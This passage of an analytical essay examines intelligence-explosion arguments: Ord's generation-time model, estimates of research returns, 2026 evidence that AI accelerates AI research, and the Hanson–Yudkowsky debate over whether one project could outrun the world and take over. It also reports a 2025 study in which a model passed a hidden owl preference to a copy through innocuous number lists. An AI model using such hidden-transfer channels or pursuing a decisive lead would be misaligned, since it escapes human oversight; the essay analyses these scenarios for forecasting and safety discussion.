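The speed of an explosion also depends on how long the first doubling takes, which *r* does not determine. With *r* = 2, the whole process takes about 3.4 times as long as the first doubling. For it to finish in Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours", the first doubling would have to take days at most.

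### What the model leaves out

The calculation holds the workforce constant within each doubling. This hardly matters, because letting the workforce grow continuously would shorten every doubling by the same proportion.

Ignoring compute matters a great deal more, because a shortage of chips for experiments could leave a larger workforce with little to do.

The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. In practice they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If doubling the workforce raised its output by only 41 per cent, but software still doubled twice for each doubling of the workforce over the long run, an explosion would still happen, but more slowly. The last row of the table would become 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months, and the total would rise from 41 months to about 75.

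*r* must also fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow, so an explosion would eventually slow down, at a level that nobody can yet estimate with confidence.

Ord also points out that *S* measures efficiency, so the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer. But he warns that some abilities might lag even with unlimited efficiency, such as those where no computer can check the answers.

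### The time around the loop

Ord's main objection to the 41 months is that the model treats improvement as continuous, while real feedback arrives in steps. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback howl builds up in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel back. In AI, the corresponding delay is the time it takes to build an improved system that can help with the next one. Ord calls this the generation time, and for a newly trained model it can be many months.

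If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, only a finite number of generations fit into a given period. Each adds a finite amount, so growth can't reach infinity in that period, however large the improvements are. To reach infinity, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit.

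The limit rules out infinite growth, which Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects anyway, but it also slows finite growth. With *r* = 2 and no limit, every doubling after the seventh falls within the last four months before growth becomes infinite at month 41. If each doubling needs a new model, and no company can design, train and test one in less than three months, the doublings instead take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3, 3 and 3 months. At month 41 the software is then 128 times better than at the start. A single generation might bring more than one doubling, in which case growth could keep accelerating, but it still wouldn't reach infinity.

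Loops in which an agent rewrites the software around its own model can be much quicker, taking only seconds or minutes, although the Darwin Gödel Machine's took longer. Ord expects such loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same, and the evidence so far supports this. He thinks AI progress could plausibly speed up while automation shortens the loop, settle into fast but steady exponential growth once the loop can get no shorter, and level off later. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times.

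### Attempts to measure r

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains why the number matters so much to people who worry about AI. If software alone can drive the acceleration, limits on hardware would not delay very powerful systems, and dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone had prepared for them. The argument requires only that returns be above the threshold, even if ability never jumps suddenly.

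The best estimates come from narrow fields with good records. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI put *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers log every change. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought adjusted the image recognition figure. They raised it to include improvements in ability not captured by a measure of efficiency, and lowered it because researchers in a software explosion would not have a growing supply of chips to experiment on. Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If the first doubling took 12 months, the third would take eight years at the bottom of that range and about four months at the top.

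Small choices can move an estimate across the threshold. Epoch AI's 1.4 goes with a finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved about every nine months. Hernandez and Brown, who held the target fixed at AlexNet's accuracy, found that it halved about every 16 months. If everything else stays the same, their slower rate turns 1.4 into

1.4 × 9/16 ≈ 0.8

and the explosion into a fizzle. Their method may also suit the question better, because methods that help only on bigger computers would be of little use to an AI confined to the chips it already has.

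Measuring the research is harder still. Nobody knows how many people have worked on language models, weighted by how much each contributed, and companies have little reason to publish it. The number of researchers and the amount of compute also rose together, so it is hard to tell from the records which produced the improvements. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and that experiments would now add more than further analysis of the same history. This seems fair, since the estimates above show that *r* is probably not ten or a tenth, but not whether it is above or below 1.

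### Why steady progress fits both views

AI has improved at a fairly steady exponential rate for years, and both sides cite this as evidence. Sceptics say that the industry has had to spend far more every year to keep up the same pace, which they see as a sign of diminishing returns. Proponents of fast self-improvement answer that the pace has held up well and will rise once machines do the research.

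Both can be right, because when research input grows exponentially, software does too, whatever the value of *r*:

growth rate of *S* = *r* × growth rate of *R*

By one estimate, the efficiency of language models triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. That makes *r* about 1.6 if research input doubles every year, but about 0.8 if it quadruples. The chart of progress is the same straight line in both cases. Which value is right depends largely on what counts as input, because compute has grown by a factor of four or five a year and the number of researchers has almost certainly grown more slowly.

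The straight line does rule out some values of *r*. If *r* were 0.5, research input would have to grow ninefold each year for efficiency to triple, and neither chips nor people have increased that fast. But this assumes that efficiency did triple each year. If larger budgets produced part of the measured gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a lower *r* becomes possible again.

The two views lead to different predictions only when the growth of input changes. If companies stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow under both views. If AI began to do most of the research, progress would accelerate with *r* above 1 and keep slowing with *r* below 1. Until about 2025, AI did very little of the research, so the lack of visible acceleration before then is weak evidence against an explosion, and the long run of steady growth is weak evidence for one.

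### The strength of the loop in 2026

By 2026, AI was helping to improve AI, and the strength of this feedback loop could be measured. Naam returned to the subject that September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He accepts that the loop exists and expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

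One way to picture this is to imagine that people make AI 1 per cent better, that the better AI then finds a further *k* per cent by itself, that this leads to another *k*² per cent, and so on. When *k* is less than 1, the total is

1 / (1 − *k*)

per cent. The loop sustains itself when *k* reaches 1. If it is now 5 to 10 times too weak, *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI adds between 11 and 25 per cent to what people achieve. That would be a useful assistant and nothing like an explosion. On the other hand, *k* need not stay where it is. Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they found that it was getting stronger.

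Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam relies partly on OpenAI's figures, which show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. He also expects diminishing returns, with each increase in ability producing less acceleration and requiring exponentially more compute and money. The article also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and estimated that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As the example of chips shows, that finding makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

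Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, argued in his 2026 essay "Lossy self-improvement" that the improvement is real but that some of it is lost to friction in each cycle. This fits the evidence from the laboratories quite well, since agents can write the code for an experiment much faster than a company can run it, judge the result and build it into the next model. It remains uncertain whether the losses keep *k* below 1, because a better model might also reduce the friction.

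The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. Noahpinion quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to research-level results in about three years through persistence and a huge number of attempts. The comparison is encouraging for the parts of AI research that a computer can check as cheaply as a proof, but testing a new way of training large models may cost millions of dollars.

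METR examined Anthropic's records and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of an acceleration that began in late 2025. According to Noahpinion, METR guesses that most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, is due to AI. This is probably the best evidence yet that the loop has begun to matter, though it rests on Anthropic's own index of ability and on data that outsiders can't see. It also doesn't show that *k* is close to 1. If AI made research 50 per cent faster and then stopped improving it, AI would have caused all of the acceleration without causing an explosion.

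The choice of index may account for some of the disagreement. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Claude Mythos Preview's results on two indices. Outside estimates on Epoch AI's index put the model on the existing trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and long computer tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. He gives more weight to programming because an AI needs it to do AI research. That is reasonable, but Anthropic has also worked hardest on programming, so a jump there may reflect where the company put its effort.

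A few more years of data would help estimate *k*, but they can't establish how the process ends. Ord shows that growth over any limited period is compatible with every kind of future. For example, monthly growth of 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 looks like the start of growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, but it would never reach infinity if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month.

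## Whether one project could outrun the rest of the world

The speed of progress in AI doesn't determine who benefits from it. A whole industry could advance together very quickly, or one company could slowly build a lead that nobody else could close. Near the end of his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that the real sticking point seemed to be "locality", meaning whether a takeoff would happen inside a single project. He put the chance of one hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent, and thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

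Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario that Hanson doubted. In it, a small team and a single AI system start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and apply it to the system. Hanson did expect growth to become extraordinarily fast one day, but with much of the economy taking part.

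### How farming and industry spread

Hanson based this on the history of economic growth, which he divided into eras in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. In each era, population or output doubled at a fairly steady rate until something made it double much faster.

| Era | Doubling time | Compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
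| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times as fast |

Hanson concluded that after another such change, the world economy would double every week to a month. His own figures imply slower growth, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks and 15 years divided by 60 is three months. In a later summary, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected a transition of roughly a decade, followed by a doubling every few months or faster.

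This forecast doesn't require machines to get any cleverer once they can do most mental work as well as people. The first such machine might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands, so the workforce could grow as fast as factories could make computers. Hanson thought these workers would probably be emulations, computer models of particular human brains, built from detailed scans.

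Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, argued that those who started each new era gained less over their rivals than those who started the one before. One reason he gave was that the economy doubled in fewer generations. With 25 years to a generation, a doubling took about 10,000 generations among hunters, 36 among farmers and less than one in the industrial era, so early adopters had less time to outbreed everyone else. Information also became easier to copy. A useful gene spreads only as its carriers displace others, whereas a farmer can learn a method from a neighbour. Economies also became more dependent on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, which gained much more relative to outsiders.

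Hanson acknowledged that the argument about generations would change if generation times did, and software generations could be very short. The other two reasons are more relevant to AI, but the evidence is thin because the history contains only two fairly well-documented transitions, and farming is a doubtful example of ideas spreading by themselves. Studies of ancient DNA have since found that farming reached much of Europe with migrants, who largely replaced or absorbed the hunters living there. One reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that farming and industrial methods were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

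Hanson's closest historical parallel to a self-improving project was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. His group demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson thought that if a small team could ever pull away from the world by improving its own tools, this one should have had a decent chance. But the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

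### Yudkowsky's case for a local takeoff

Yudkowsky found it "flabbergasting" that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI, since the mouse did not improve Engelbart's brain. He compared such an AI to the origin of life instead. The first molecule that copied itself had no competitors to trade with, and everything alive today descends from it. Hanson agreed about the history, but thought information had become much harder to contain since then.

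Hanson and Yudkowsky also agreed on many of the factors that affect how far a winner gets ahead. Hanson's list included information leaks and shared standards, which narrow the gap between competitors, and designs whose quality depends on a few crucial choices, which widen it. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added several more factors, including how much the competitors' designs differ and how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself.

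He thought the differences between AI designs would keep gains inside one system. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it and builds further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He expected this even if both ran the same source code. If their designs differed, their makers would have to do an immense amount of work before the AIs could exchange even simple facts. It would usually be easier for each to learn everything again from raw data.

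Improvements to the code would face the same barrier. An AI could sell a general insight to another AI that understood it. But he thought an AI able to understand and apply such insights could also do AI theory, and so would already be at the point where he expected takeoff to begin. He made an exception for AIs deliberately built to exchange thoughts with closely related AIs.

Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was looking at an immature field, and that most new technologies start in many forms before converging on one that later seems obvious, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Visionaries each start from scratch, but commercial developers have good reasons to adopt standards and share their work. He also questioned how far a lone project could get on insight. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), which he still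 considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

Even if AIs did trade, Yudkowsky thought people would be left out, because nobody can install an improvement in a human brain. He compared humanity to a country that can't adopt new technology or receive investment. Hanson also expected unequal gains. He thought owners of land and of businesses that supplied the machines would get rich extremely fast, while wages might fall too low for most people to live on. Growth shared among companies could therefore still leave out most workers.

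### What AI developers share

AI designs did converge. Nearly all leading language models now use some version of the transformer, so an improvement to one often works in the others. For example, FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, computes the same attention weights as earlier methods but moves less data in and out of the chip's memory. Developers could adopt it without redesigning their models because those models already used attention.

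Methods also spread when people change jobs. Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, and by 2023 all of them had left the company, most to found or join other AI companies. This is how Hanson expected an industry to behave.

Developers reuse trained models too. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and train further for a particular job. A developer without access to a model's weights can still train another model to imitate its answers. When DeepSeek announced R1 in 2025, it reported training a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition in a single attempt. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size by trial and error,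 which cost more, it solved only 47 per cent.

But Yudkowsky was largely right about the inside of separately trained networks. Suppose a layer contains *n* artificial neurons. Renumbering them, along with their connections, changes nothing about the network's answers, so there are

*n*! = *n* · (*n* − 1) · … · 2 · 1

equivalent arrangements. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, this number has more than 2,500 digits. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost never end up with the same arrangement, even if they run identical code. If someone averages their weights, a neuron that responds to fur in one network may get mixed with a neuron that responds to wheels in the other.

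The situation is different when two models descend from the same trained model. Let θ₀ stand for the weights of that parent, and θ_A and θ_B for the weights after further training on two different tasks. A developer can often combine the two skills by adding both sets of changes to the parent:

θ_new = θ₀ + (θ_A − θ₀) + (θ_B − θ₀)

In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues found that this worked well for many pairs of tasks, usually with only a small loss of accuracy. It works because both models kept most of their parent's internal arrangement. This is close to Yudkowsky's exception for related AIs, although nobody had to design the parent for such exchanges.

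Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an odder example of the same thing in 2025. They told a language model to love owls, then had it write lists of numbers that didn't mention owls. When they trained a copy of the original model on these lists, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The preference generally didn't transfer to a model from a different family, because the second model needed much the same starting weights as the first.

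Yudkowsky correctly expected different AIs to have trouble exchanging thoughts directly, but this has hindered knowledge sharing much less than he supposed. He thought AIs would need a special language to share knowledge, but language models learn from ordinary text, so a developer can transfer much of one model's knowledge by training another on its written answers. This is slower than copying weights and leaves some things out, but it works between models with entirely different internals.

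Some readers of the 2023 review of the debate thought the evidence on this point favoured Yudkowsky. One argued that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch, as his view predicted. Another thought separately trained language models had little to gain from exchanging what they had learned, because they had been trained on much the same text and so knew much the same things. If that explanation is right, frequent retraining is weak evidence of how hard such an exchange would be. Researchers could test the difficulty by keeping one fact out of the first model's training text and another out of the second's, then trying to produce a model that knows both without training on any more text.

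### How far ahead the leaders are

The gaps between developers have been small. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were roughly four months behind the best models overall. Models also held first place only briefly, for a median of about seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026.

Secrecy has not protected a lead for long either. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as the full version of o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and a description of its training method.

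A trailing company can look closer to the leader than it is, because developers can train a model to do well on familiar tests. Imitation also helps a company catch up more than it helps it overtake. But someone who expected in 2008 that improvements would stay inside the project that made them would have been surprised to see so many companies so close together. Yudkowsky could answer that his prediction was about AIs improving themselves, and that people were still doing most of the research during these years. That is fair, but he based the prediction partly on the variety of AI designs, and much of that variety has since disappeared.

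### How a lead could still grow

A rival can learn a new method from a paper or a former employee, but it has to build its own data centres, and only a few companies can afford the largest ones. If progress continues to depend on large training runs, most of the world will be unable to keep up even if every method is public. But that would still leave several companies at the front rather than one. Those companies also depend on a small number of chip manufacturers. This fits Hanson's point about interdependence, since an AI project can't get far ahead of the world economy while it depends on that economy for chips.

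Public rankings omit models that companies use only internally. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. During that time, outsiders could not study the model or train other models on its answers. But Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. The case is good evidence that companies have better models than the public can use, and suggests that their rivals may have similar models at about the same time.

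Automated research could reduce the leaks of knowledge that have kept developers close together. Today, thousands of researchers know how their employers' models work, and they talk, publish and change jobs. If AI agents did most of this work inside one company, fewer people would need to know the details, and the agents would not leave for a competitor. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, so this is no longer a remote possibility.

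Faster research would also make a lead of a given length more valuable. By the lowest of the estimates for language models, algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so a lead of four months is worth a factor of

3^(1/3) ≈ 1.4

If automation packed ten years of progress into one, the same four months would be worth

3^(10/3) ≈ 39

A company that needed 39 times as many chips as its rival to do the same work would be in serious trouble. But if the followers also automated their research and caught up ten times as fast, they would be only 12 days behind, though they would still need 1.4 times as many chips. Hanson's argument from history relies on something like this shorter delay, because he assumed that a leader's advantage lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on the followers reacting too slowly, perhaps because they don't know what has happened or can't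 get the computing power in time.

Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still thought a local takeoff unlikely. He said that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each quite rare, and a local takeoff would need all three at once. If each occurred in one important technology out of ten, independently of the others, one in a thousand would have all three features. One reader objected that the first two are probably related, since an ability to self-improve would cause sudden progress. If every very lumpy advance also improved abilities broadly, the figure would be one in a hundred.

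The transformer arguably had two of these features. It improved AI at a very wide range of tasks, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, it accounts for a large part of the measured gain in efficiency since 2012. But Google published it. Its full value also became clear only as developers trained larger models, so Google might not have known how valuable it was even if it had kept it secret. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that Hanson wanted to see more examples of big, lumpy innovations that had greatly improved performance. The transformer seems a fairly good one. It weakens his claim that such advances are rare, but its publication supports his claim that they spread.

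### The score of the 2008 debate

The 2023 reviewer gave Hanson a slight advantage overall, partly because of how sharing had turned out. The table lists the main predictions in the review, with some objections from the comments.

| Question | Reviewer's verdict | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yudkowsky | – |
| Would AI come before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, by a little | – |
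| Could AIs easily share knowledge? | Hanson | Separately trained models can't exchange it directly |
| Would better methods spread? | Hanson | Yudkowsky may not have meant methods that people discover |
| Did hardware matter as much as algorithms? | Hanson | Old hardware might have gone far with new algorithms |
| Would AI need human knowledge? | Too unclear | Language models rely heavily on it |
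| Would a few big insights be enough? | Too unclear | GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3 mainly in scale |

On the clear items, Hanson won three and Yudkowsky two. The reviewer thought that someone who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a tie. The two questions about sharing also overlap, since both are about whether gains stay inside one system. If they count as one question, the score is two each, and if the commenters are right about knowledge, Yudkowsky is slightly ahead. So the total depends a lot on how one divides the debate into questions.

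People looking at the same history disagreed about how much hardware mattered. One commenter imagined sending either modern AI chips or modern AI papers back to 2008. The commenter thought that researchers with only the chips might have invented transformers somewhat sooner, while researchers with the papers could have made rapid progress on the hardware they already had and would have known why to buy more. This is a reasonable argument that algorithms matter, but the transformer's advantage is smaller at small sizes, which suggests that the papers would have been less useful in 2008 than they are now.

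The reviewer also compared Hanson's insistence on ideas that economists had already tested on other cases with Yudkowsky's practice of working out many of his own. Ordinary economics correctly suggested that AI designs would converge and that competitors would benefit from one another's work. But Yudkowsky had warned that many theories can fit the same past, and that a theory tested in one field may fail in another. Hanson's preference for emulations is an example of this danger, since he reached it by projecting trends in computing and brain scanning, and AI has advanced far more quickly.

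Another commenter, who had read the debate before and skimmed it again, thought Yudkowsky came off better. This commenter said Yudkowsky had made some major mistakes, such as dismissing large neural networks, but thought most of his arguments could be fixed and Hanson's position was harder to defend. A different reader doubted that either man had made real forecasts, writing that a prediction might have been astrology all along if people still seriously disagree about whether it came true after its time has passed.
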